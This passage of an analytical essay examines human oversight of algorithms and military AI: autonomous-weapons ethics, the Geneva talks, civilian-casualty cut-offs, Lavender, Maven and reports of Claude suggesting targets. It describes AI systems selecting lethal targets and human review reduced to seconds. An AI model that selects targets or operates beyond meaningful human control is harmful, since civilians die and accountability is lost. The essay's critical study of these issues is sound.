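Drawing on experiments like these, Green argues that most of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably spot an algorithm's mistakes, although policies on human oversight assume that they can. The remedies that lawmakers favour may not help either. In several experiments, explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong. This counts against Buchanan's hope that a program which shows its reasoning is safer, at least when the user lacks the expertise to test that reasoning.

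Green also argues that oversight rules do harm by making bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use a score that is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

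Some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the human reviewer hardly ever disagrees with the machine. This gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of it. Suppose a program gets 80 per cent of yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer who can't tell which are wrong overrides a quarter of them at random. The office is then right in 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 per cent of cases, so its error rate rises from 20 to 35 per cent even though it meets the standard for human involvement.

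Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, the agency would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm is suitable for the task and reliable. If people are to work with the algorithm, the agency would also need experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use it, showing that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Decisions that need a lot of discretion would stay with people unless research showed that an algorithm helped them, and an untrustworthy algorithm would have no part in such decisions.

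Dane County is a good example of why this procedure is useful, since the county learned from the trial that the tool was of little use. But the trial also complicates Green's argument, because the commissioners made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price offer a different answer in "Humans in the Loop" (2023). They point out that a person in the process may have jobs other than correcting errors, such as giving reasons, treating the claimant with respect, slowing the process down or taking responsibility. An official who never improves a decision might still do some of these well. But agencies would have to say which job they mean, and many of the policies Green collected promise protection against mistakes.

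The burden of proof also falls only on the algorithm. A caseworker with a checklist does not have to show that she treats claimants fairly before she starts work, although the asylum judges in Miami would probably have failed such a test. Green answers that rejecting an algorithm need not mean keeping things as they are, but his procedure does not examine the alternatives. Requiring public approval would not have stopped every bad scheme either. Dutch voters and politicians wanted to be strict about benefit fraud, and might well have approved a report that promised this.

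### Who takes the blame

A person given the last of Crootof and her colleagues' jobs, taking responsibility, can end up blamed unfairly. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when a complex system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control over the failure, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

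One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. The startled pilots made errors that stalled a flyable aircraft, and much of the public discussion centred on those errors. Elish stressed that the automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and had then returned control to them just when those conditions arose.

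Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested an innocent black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", but he had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detective deserved some blame for not investigating properly, but the chief had chosen to give his officers a tool that was nearly always wrong.

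Devitt (2022) extends the argument to soldiers who work with AI. Armies tend to blame civilian deaths on bad apples, who kill deliberately, or mad apples, who have broken down. Devitt adds "cooked apples", good soldiers whom an army puts in a position where they cannot act well. On her account, a person deserves moral blame only if he knew what was happening, could have intervened and was free to decide. A soldier who has a few seconds to approve a machine's assessment, and no way to check it, may meet none of these conditions and still be the one who faces an inquiry. He may also suffer by becoming detached from the work or feeling guilty about deaths he could not have prevented.

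These interpretations of selected cases do not measure how often blame falls on operators, and there are clear exceptions. The Navy did not punish Captain Rogers for shooting down an airliner, and the Robodebt inquiry criticised ministers and heads of department most harshly. The argument fits best where the operator is junior and the institution controls the investigation.

### Losing the skill

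If people rely on a machine for long enough, they may lose the ability to do without it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983). She wrote that designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave a person to take over in emergencies, which require the most skill even though the person has had the least practice at handling them.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in patients or workload could explain some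 of the drop, but it was surprisingly fast for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Emely Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the proportion of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The advice improved their accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

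This evidence establishes one kind of weakening of judgement fairly well. People who have a machine to watch for problems miss some they would otherwise have noticed, and they sometimes accept bad advice they could have checked. How often they accept it varies from about 65 per cent of the time in the flight simulator to a predicted 8 per cent among the West Point cadets. The effect is smaller in courts, and in Dane County the advice changed some decisions without making them detectably better or worse.

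Extending these findings to moral judgement is mostly inference. Questions about a gauge, an aircraft's tail or a tumour have right answers, and the bail studies checked decisions against new arrests or missed court dates. None of these experiments recorded whether participants had thought about what they owed to the person in front of them. The closest evidence comes from simulated bail and sentencing decisions. Green reports that a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, often without realising it. That looks like a change in what people think matters, though the defendants were imaginary. A researcher could test for the same change in the benefit office by giving caseworkers files like the cleaner's, with and without a fraud score, and checking whether they still include her brother's divorce among their reasons.

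## The argument over autonomous weapons, 2007–2026

In the experiments with cadets and court commissioners, a person could reject the machine's advice before anything happened. An autonomous weapon removes that opportunity. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines it as a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention (Outlook India, 2026). Its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or speed, and its software compares these with a stored target profile.

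The definition depends on what the weapon does, not on how sophisticated it is. A drone that an officer sends to find army trucks somewhere in a ten-kilometre square is autonomous in this sense, but one that steers itself to a bridge the officer picked is not. As Anews points out, an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where.

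Some weapons have worked this way for decades. Warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects a radar, then dives into it. The guns raise few moral worries, because a missile carries nobody. The philosophical argument is mostly about weapons that would choose among people, or among objects with people near them. (Systems that only recommend targets to an officer raise different problems, which the next section covers.)

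### Who would be responsible

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the debate its best-known argument in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A court could charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asked whom it could charge when the aircraft made the decision.

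1. Killing in war is permissible only if there is somebody whom others can fairly hold responsible for the deaths.
2. The programmers are not responsible. They may have warned the army that the machine sometimes chooses badly, and a machine that learns will make choices they did not foresee.
3. The commander is not responsible, because he could neither predict nor control this choice.
4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
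5. Armies therefore ought not to use such machines.

Philosophers call the missing culprit a "responsibility gap", a term that Andreas Matthias had applied to learning machines in 2004.

The argument requires a machine independent enough that no human is responsible for its choice, but not so independent that people could blame it as they would blame a person. Sparrow compared such a machine to a child soldier. Simpler weapons do not obviously fit the description. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, report the objections of Deane Baker, who holds that humans always make the decision to kill, and Kevin Jon Heller, who holds that the weapon only carries out targeting rules that people have programmed into it. Heller's objection is very close to Samuel's reply to Wiener in 1960 and has the same weakness. Renic and Schwarz answer that developers train these systems as well as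 program them, and may not have foreseen what a trained system will do in a particular street.

Suppose that in trials a weapon mistakes a bus for an army truck once in every 50 encounters. A captain who knows this and releases it over a road where 100 buses will pass has to expect it to attack about two of them. She is responsible for taking that risk even though she does not know which two, just as she would be if she shelled the road. Now suppose that it has snowed, nobody tested the weapon on snow-covered buses, and it attacks 20. Somebody was careless, but nobody intended those deaths or knowingly ran a risk of that size, and a war-crimes conviction requires roughly one or the other.

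The remaining gap is therefore mostly in criminal law, and it covers errors that nobody foresaw. There are proposals for filling it. Rebecca Crootof argued in "War Torts" (2016) that states should pay for serious harm their autonomous weapons do, whether or not any individual was at fault. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens (2015) suggested that a sufficiently senior person could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does. This person seems to resemble one of Elish's moral crumple zones, but would be powerful and would have volunteered.

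Sparrow might reply that compensation is not enough, since he thought the least an army owes its enemies is that someone accept responsibility for their deaths. But armies already often fail to meet this standard, as in the case of the *Vincennes*.

### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thought that autonomous weapons might make war less cruel. He set out the case in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), starting from how soldiers behave. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted that they had needlessly hit or kicked civilians or damaged their property. Fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. A robot feels no anger or fear and has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was certain of its target.

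Arkin designed an "ethical governor", a program that would check each proposed attack against the laws of war and the mission's orders, and block any attack that broke them. He claimed only that robots might eventually do better than soldiers in some limited situations.

Autonomous weapons can be compared with unguided weapons as well as with soldiers. El País's *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* mentions experts who think the law should one day require weapons to have AI, because an ordinary shell or unguided bomb hits whatever is there.

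Critics doubted that the governor could work. The law forbids attacks that can be expected to do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military advantage. A program can enforce this only if somebody has specified how much civilian harm each kind of target justifies, an exchange rate that RAND's economists could not find. A governor would therefore move the judgement to whoever set those values. Noel Sharkey and Lucy Suchman argued in 2013 that robots were also not good enough at telling civilians from combatants.

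Anger may not be the main problem either. Renic and Schwarz cite research that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties caused by American forces in Afghanistan to people misidentifying targets. A machine that recognised targets better would have saved some of those lives, but staying calmer would not have been enough.

A robot that feels no anger also feels no reluctance to kill. Bauman's account of the Holocaust suggests that mass killing does not need much passion, and the machines in Köbis and colleagues' experiments refused unethical instructions less often than people did. An army that wanted a massacre could switch off the governor. Human reluctance may offer little protection, though, since few of the policemen at Józefów accepted the offer to be excused from the shooting.

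Even if Arkin was right about each attack, the total number of attacks that wrongly kill civilians could still rise. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill civilians in 5 per cent of them, or 50. If robots do so in only 2 per cent of attacks, but cost so little and risk so few lives that the army makes 4,000 attacks, the number rises to 80.

### A human decision to kill

In "On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2012), Peter Asaro, an American philosopher of technology, argued that killing someone is arbitrary unless a human being has considered whether to do it, and that people therefore have a duty not to hand that decision to a machine, however accurate it is. He compared this to the courts, where a defendant is entitled to have a person weigh the evidence and consider whether the rule fits the case. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, added that a person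 about to be killed by a machine cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity.

But most people killed in war today do not get this chance. A gunner who shells a trench 20 kilometres away has not considered the men in it one by one, and they cannot surrender to him. Autonomous weapons do differ from artillery, but the difference is one of degree. Asaro's defenders can say that the gunner has at least decided to attack that trench at that time, with some idea of who is in it, whereas the person who launches an autonomous weapon may have chosen only a type of target.

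Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* (2026) relays the ICRC's point that a fighter who throws down his weapon becomes protected within seconds, and that recognising this may depend on reading a gesture in context. A soldier at close range can sometimes do that, so Asaro's argument is much more persuasive against a drone that hunts individuals through a town than against one that replaces artillery.

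Asaro's argument is also harder to defend if robots are more accurate than soldiers. If robots would kill ten civilians where soldiers would kill twenty, he has to accept ten extra deaths for the sake of a human decision. He could answer that respecting rights often means accepting worse outcomes, and that a state may not abolish trials even if a statistical test would convict fewer innocent people. But defendants can benefit from a trial, and it is harder to say how the ten additional civilians benefit from being killed by a person's mistake.

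### Acting for the right reasons

In "Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons" (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments about what a human would have contributed to a decision left to an autonomous weapon.

The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. For example, the rule "never fire at someone who is unarmed" gives a doubtful answer when an unarmed man with a radio is directing mortar fire at a village, but an exception for people using radios would also cover a boy calling his mother. People handle such cases by noticing what matters, imagining how things might be otherwise and revising their principles in light of particular cases. Purves and his co-authors think that a robot could not do any of these things, and so could not reproduce human moral judgement.

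Learned models make this argument less secure than it looked in 2015, because nobody writes their rules. As El País notes, these models can handle situations that their makers did not foresee, though nobody can fully predict what they will do. A model might therefore match people's verdicts in most cases without anyone having codified them. The three philosophers could reply that imitating verdicts is not the same as judging, but they would then be conceding that the machine could get the right answers and objecting only to how it gets them.

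A second argument against autonomous weapons starts from the case of a man who enlists because he wants to kill members of an ethnic group he hates, but who always obeys the laws of war. Even if he kills exactly the people a decent soldier would have killed, it seems wrong to send him when a decent soldier is available. A robot cannot act for moral reasons either, so there is something wrong with sending one, even if it makes no mistakes. The argument's proponents accept that this objection could be outweighed if robots saved enough lives.

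The obvious response is that the commander's reasons are sufficient, just as a rifle needs no reasons of its own because the person who fires it has them. Jenkins and Purves partly supported this view themselves in a 2016 reply to Sparrow, which denied that using autonomous weapons differs from using accepted ones in the respect shown to the people killed. The hateful soldier is also a poor comparison, because he has a bad motive and a robot has none.

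Whether the commander's reasons suffice depends on what she can know at launch. Suppose she sends a weapon to destroy the tanks in a valley because they threaten her troops. That reason applies to every tank if there are no morally important differences between them. But the crew of the third tank may have climbed out with their hands up, and a family may be sheltering behind the fourth. She would have wanted to spare both, but she does not know about them, and the weapon cannot respond to them unless someone has designed it to detect surrendering soldiers and civilians. Her reasons at launch would apply to nearly everything that might happen in an attack on warships on the open sea, but to much less in a town.

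### What systematic killing does to people

Renic and Schwarz look at both the individual attack and the organisation that uses the weapon. They argue that autonomous weapons continue a long history of systematic killing, which degrades both its targets and the people who carry it out. They add that using these weapons is not morally close to genocide.

Targets suffer because the system reduces each person to a category that they cannot contest. In the Boer War, British columns under Herbert Kitchener swept the country as if on a sporting shoot and counted a weekly "bag" of killed, wounded and captured. An American intelligence source said that analysts in the drone programme stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector". With an autonomous weapon, software applies the category, which is a statistical pattern.

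Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman to describe the effect on those who kill. In 1973, Kelman described three processes that weaken people's inhibitions against violence.

- **Authorisation:** someone in authority approves the killing, so the person who does it no longer feels that the decision is his.
- **Routinisation:** the work becomes a series of small tasks, and there are fewer moments at which anyone might ask whether it is right.
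- **Dehumanisation:** people stop seeing the victims as human, and the killers lose their own sense of being people who make choices.

Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons strengthen all three. The machine's apparent superiority gives it authority, and the work is divided among designers, programmers, commanders and operators. President Obama said that the machinery of the drone programme "started becoming too easy" and he had to impose reforms. His remark also lends some support to the worry that making killing easier leads to more of it.

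This is a claim that judgement is weakened, and the history makes it plausible. But people ran all of these systems, so the examples show that armies can kill in this way without autonomous weapons. They are weaker evidence that such weapons would make the killing worse. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that many drone operators found their work intimate and distressing, and that the dehumanisation happened mainly among policymakers. Other philosophers see sparing soldiers this distress as an advantage of autonomous weapons. One reply is that distress sometimes makes people stop, although nobody has measured how often.

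### Tracking and tracing

Many campaigners and governments want a rule requiring "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 popularised from 2013. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a precise meaning in "Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems" (2018). They adapted a theory of free will which holds that a person controls an action if the process that produces it is the person's own and responds to reasons.

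- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** for whatever the system does, there is at least one person in its design or use who understands what it can do and who appreciates that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles until it finds a target. Suppose a captain launches one to destroy enemy radars in a valley over the next 40 minutes. She also wants to spare the patients at a clinic there.

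| Arrangement | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| It dives on any radar signal, and the captain knows this | Fails if the enemy puts a radar beside the clinic | Met |
| It breaks off if it detects civilians nearby, and the captain has trained with it and knows when it fails to see them | Met, as far as its sensors allow | Met |
| It is the same munition, but the captain has read only a leaflet and its engineers do not know where she will use it | Met, as far as its sensors allow | Fails |
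| An operator approves each dive within three seconds from a blurred image | Fails | Fails |

In the last row, a human is in the loop but there is no meaningful control, whereas in the second there is control although nobody approves the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore avoids the mistake, which Green found in many oversight policies, of treating a person's presence as control. Control on their account also depends on where the weapon is used, so the simple munition in the first row would satisfy both conditions over an empty desert.

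Tracing also shows what is wrong in Sparrow's example. If no one understands the weapon well enough to answer for it, the army has deployed it too early, and whoever allowed that can be blamed.

The conditions are hard to apply, partly because the account does not specify how reliably a munition must detect civilians before it counts as tracking the captain's reasons. It is also unclear whose reasons matter. If a commander wants to kill civilians, a weapon that responds perfectly to his wishes is under his control, but that control does not protect them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the weapon to track the relevant moral reasons, but someone still has to decide which reasons are relevant.

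### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington research institute, called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

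According to the Ukrainian account, people programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, where it was to pick its exact target by itself, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a building on the way in and never reached the station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the drones in this series of attacks had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that none of the six or so in the group was transmitting. Investigators found small Nvidia computers inside the drones. Ukrainian officials said the one from the fatal drone was not encrypted, so experts could read its stored terrain images and the code showing which kinds of object it had been trained to recognise and attack.

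The missing antenna is weak evidence, because a drone can follow a preset route. El País notes that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip, but a drone that navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored images might well use one, even if it selects no targets. The code is therefore the most important evidence, and it comes from one side in the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed three people does not appear in the Times article. Outlook India reports that Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone selected its own target. Because the drone struck a building first, the point of impact cannot show whether it had already chosen a target, or which one.

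If the Ukrainian account is right, a person still made the gravest decision, which was to send an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Local air-defence officials say that Russia has repeatedly aimed such tests at civilian targets. The drone's choice between a propane tank and a pump matters little by comparison. The case is also poor evidence of a responsibility gap, since anyone who orders such an attack can foresee that bystanders may die, whichever target the drone picks. It does show that a computer costing a few hundred dollars may be enough to choose the final target without a person. Ukraine is testing similar systems in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that the systems had aimed at fuel stores and military equipment and had killed no civilians.

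### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) blames a few military powers, mainly India, Israel, Russia and the United States, for repeatedly using the consensus rule to prevent treaty negotiations. In the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, 166 countries voted for a resolution on the subject in December 2024 and three voted against.

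The United States has long preferred its own wording. A 2012 Pentagon directive, reissued in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human in the loop. American officials have argued that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that people can exercise judgement when they decide to deploy it. This is partly reasonable, because a ship's gun has to fire at a missile within seconds. But "appropriate" sets no minimum, so nearly all the restraint comes from the reviews that the directive also requires before the military develops or fields many of these weapons.

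A group of government experts finished three years of work on the night of 4 September 2026 by agreeing on a set of non-binding elements for a possible instrument. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* includes a transcript of the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarising them. The elements describe what a lethal autonomous weapon is, require control and human judgement so that its use complies with the law of armed conflict, and call for measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability.

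Whether a weapon fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what its makers built it for. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a particular formation identified by the people planning an attack is a "specific group of targets", whereas a weapon that is given only a category and finds the members itself falls within the description. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows how hard this distinction can be to draw. "Propane tanks" is a category, but the tanks at one named petrol station could arguably be a specific group that people had already chosen.

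The final text is weaker than earlier drafts. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the group removed references to ethical considerations, design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Several of these bear directly on tracking and tracing. If nobody can predict a weapon or explain what it did, it is hard to find someone who understood it well enough to be held responsible for it. The text keeps part of this idea, since its elements still call for people to be able to understand a weapon's use and likely effects.

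States can also read the same words differently. Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said that human control was important but each state should decide what form it takes. An army could satisfy either reading by having an officer exercise judgement only once, when the weapon is launched.

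The treaty's members met again from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating a binding agreement to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. They argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, Al Bayan reports. Russia had also disputed the agenda on the first day, and some formal meetings were cancelled because of procedural objections.

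The delegates compromised on the last day. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and in 2028 they will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", Anews reports, though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before. Campaigners have suggested moving the negotiations to the Assembly, where the objectors could not block a treaty but could decline to join it.

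## AI in military targeting, 2003–2026

The Geneva talks cover weapons that choose their own targets after launch, but not software that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides whether to attack. Armies have added such decision-support systems to a planning process that already relied on numerical estimates and formal checks, and that had sometimes failed badly without AI.

### The targeting cycle and the law

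American forces plan attacks in a cycle of six phases, and NATO uses nearly the same one.

1. The commander sets the objectives.
2. Staff look for possible targets, check the intelligence on them and rank them.
3. Planners work out which weapons could do the job and how much harm each might do to civilians.
4. The commander approves targets and assigns forces to them.
5. Crews carry out the attack, after checking that nothing important has changed.
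6. Analysts assess the damage, and planners use what they learn in the next round.

The commander chooses the aim in the first phase of the targeting cycle, and people judge the particular case in the next four. The sixth phase is part of the review. Most of the rules come from outside the cycle, from the laws of war and orders from higher command.

The law of war imposes three main duties on attackers. They must distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian buildings. They must take all feasible precautions, including verifying the target and choosing a weapon and a time that will spare civilians. They must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This last duty is the rule of proportionality, and the quoted wording comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States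 never ratified the protocol but accepts that the rule binds it.

Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected at the time. If a bus unexpectedly drives onto a bridge just before a missile hits it, the attack may have been lawful even though 40 passengers died. A commander who bombs a crowded market to kill one sentry has probably broken the rule even if, by luck, nobody else is hurt. The law does not specify how many civilian deaths a bridge or a sentry is worth. Taking precautions is a separate duty, so a commander who can wait until the market closes must wait, however valuable the target is.

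### A number that sends decisions upwards

To apply the rule, planners must estimate how many civilians an attack will kill. In a simplified version, they multiply the floor area the blast will reach by the number of people expected per square metre, and then by the share of those people they expect to die. Suppose a bomb would damage 2,000 square metres of flats. At night there are three people per 100 square metres, so 60 people are at risk, and if a quarter of them would die, the estimate is 15 deaths. If only one person per 100 square metres is at home during the day, the estimate falls to five, which gives the planners a reason to attack by day.

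The estimate of civilian harm usually leaves out later effects, such as deaths after a bomb cuts off a hospital's water. It also depends on knowing what the target is. If the records list a school as a barracks, the planners will count no children in it.

For some years the American military combined these estimates with a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". If the expected number of civilian deaths reached the cut-off, the local commander had to ask someone more senior for approval. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the cut-off was about 30, and strikes expected to kill more civilians than that needed approval from the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. In July 2003, Michael Gordon of the New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that all were approved.

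The cut-off only determined who made the decision. In this invented example it is ten.

| | Rifle store | Enemy headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Expected civilian deaths | 9 | 12 |
| Military advantage | A few dozen old rifles | Would probably end the siege of a city |
| Who decides | Local commander | Senior commander |
| Proportionate? | Almost certainly not | Possibly |

The local commander has the authority to bomb the rifle store, but the law almost certainly forbids it. Officers under pressure can easily confuse authority with legality. An officer who can approve strikes expected to kill fewer than ten civilians may come to think of nine deaths as acceptable. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to the first number given anchoring. His staff may also change the weapon on a strike expected to kill 12 people until the estimate falls to nine, and then stop, although another hour's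 work might have reduced it to two. If he orders 40 strikes at nine deaths each, he can expect to kill 360 civilians without a senior officer considering any of those deaths.

The number also covers only civilian deaths, not the military advantage they are weighed against. The essay *Kill Chain* recounts that Marc Garlasco, the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting in 2003, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders, none of which killed the intended person. However carefully his staff had estimated the civilian deaths, the strikes did not produce the military advantage they had weighed against those deaths.

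The Pentagon had dropped the cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018. Defenders of the cut-offs had a reasonable case, since a cut-off at least forces a senior person to look at the worst strikes. Removing the number doesn't make local commanders think harder, and some rule still has to determine which decisions go to senior commanders.

### Lavender and the Gospel

In the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, Israel reportedly used much higher limits together with software that produced far more targets. Most of the claims come from two articles by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine.

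"A mass assassination factory" (November 2023) described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings to attack. Israel's army had acknowledged using it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said that such a system produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas intelligence staff had once produced about 50 a year. The army described its aim as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification a person makes. Such a match could result from an excellent machine or from officers who agree with whatever it recommends.

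The second article, "Lavender" (April 2024), relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender scored almost every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, based on features such as their contacts and how often they changed phones. It marked up to 37,000 people, a total that depended on the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. One source who had worked with the developers was troubled that the examples used to train the system included employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry, who were not necessarily fighters. Whoever chose those examples helped decide what the program would detect, as with the hospital score that predicted cost instead of illness.

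According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender was right about 90 per cent of the time, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the underlying data. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks.

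Checking that a target is male catches only some of Lavender's errors. Suppose the system marks 100 people, and ten of them, seven men and three women, are not militants. The officer removes the three women, but the seven men stay among the remaining 97 targets. He is asked only to check the target's sex, which he can do in 20 seconds, and not to judge whether the target is a militant.

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. It often bombed junior militants at home with unguided bombs, which are cheaper than guided ones.

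The army denied much of this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed proportionality separately for every strike.

Nobody outside the army can settle the dispute over the scores or the 20 seconds. The claims about civilian deaths have better support. In December 2024 Patrick Kingsley and colleagues at the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk. In earlier wars the limit had often been zero and had rarely reached ten. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed and said they remained lawful. If the reporting is right, commanders made the gravest choice openly among themselves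 on the first day of the war and did not need an algorithm to make it. The software mattered because a limit of 20 does much more harm when applied to thousands of names.

### What Maven does

The main American system began in 2017 as Project Maven, an attempt to use computers to review drone footage that military analysts had no time to watch. Google took the contract, but in 2018 more than 4,000 of its employees signed a letter opposing the work. Google then gave up the contract, and the software company Palantir took over.

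*Kill Chain*, which the historian Kevin Baker wrote in March 2026 from product demonstrations and other public material, describes Palantir's Maven Smart System. Staff used to copy information between eight or nine separate programs, which Maven brings together on one screen. Some of its software recognises objects in satellite pictures or combines data from radar and drones. An operator turns a point on the map into a possible target with three clicks. The target then moves across a board whose columns represent the stages of the process, like a task in an office planning program. Maven ranks the available aircraft and weapons, an officer chooses among them, and the target goes either to another officer for approval or straight to the people who will attack it.

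Sources disagree about the role of large language models. Baker writes that they arrived only in 2024, and that they summarise documents and answer questions but do not detect targets or match weapons to them. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Claude, Anthropic's language model, was embedded in Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Both could be partly right, since a model that summarises files on existing targets might also rank them, but in that case Claude would not have found the targets itself.

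The army tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Twenty soldiers using it handled a workload comparable to that of the roughly 2,000 people who did the targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. If the 20 soldiers divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

Even 72 seconds per target is possible only if one person reviews each target. If a second soldier checks the first one's work, each has 36 seconds, and with four reviewers, each has 18. But the figure comes from a goal for an exercise, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target in a real war. Some quick decisions are also reasonable, such as dismissing a farm vehicle that the software has misclassified as a tank.

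The pace against Iran was slower but still very fast. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Bloomberg's account of a Pentagon inquiry, reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets, which had taken staff hours in past wars, now took several minutes.

### The school at Minab

One of those targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. On the morning of 28 February 2026, after news that bombs were falling on Tehran, teachers began phoning parents to collect their children. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports that one father collected his ten-year-old son, went on to a supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Two young relatives had stayed behind to wait for their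 own father.

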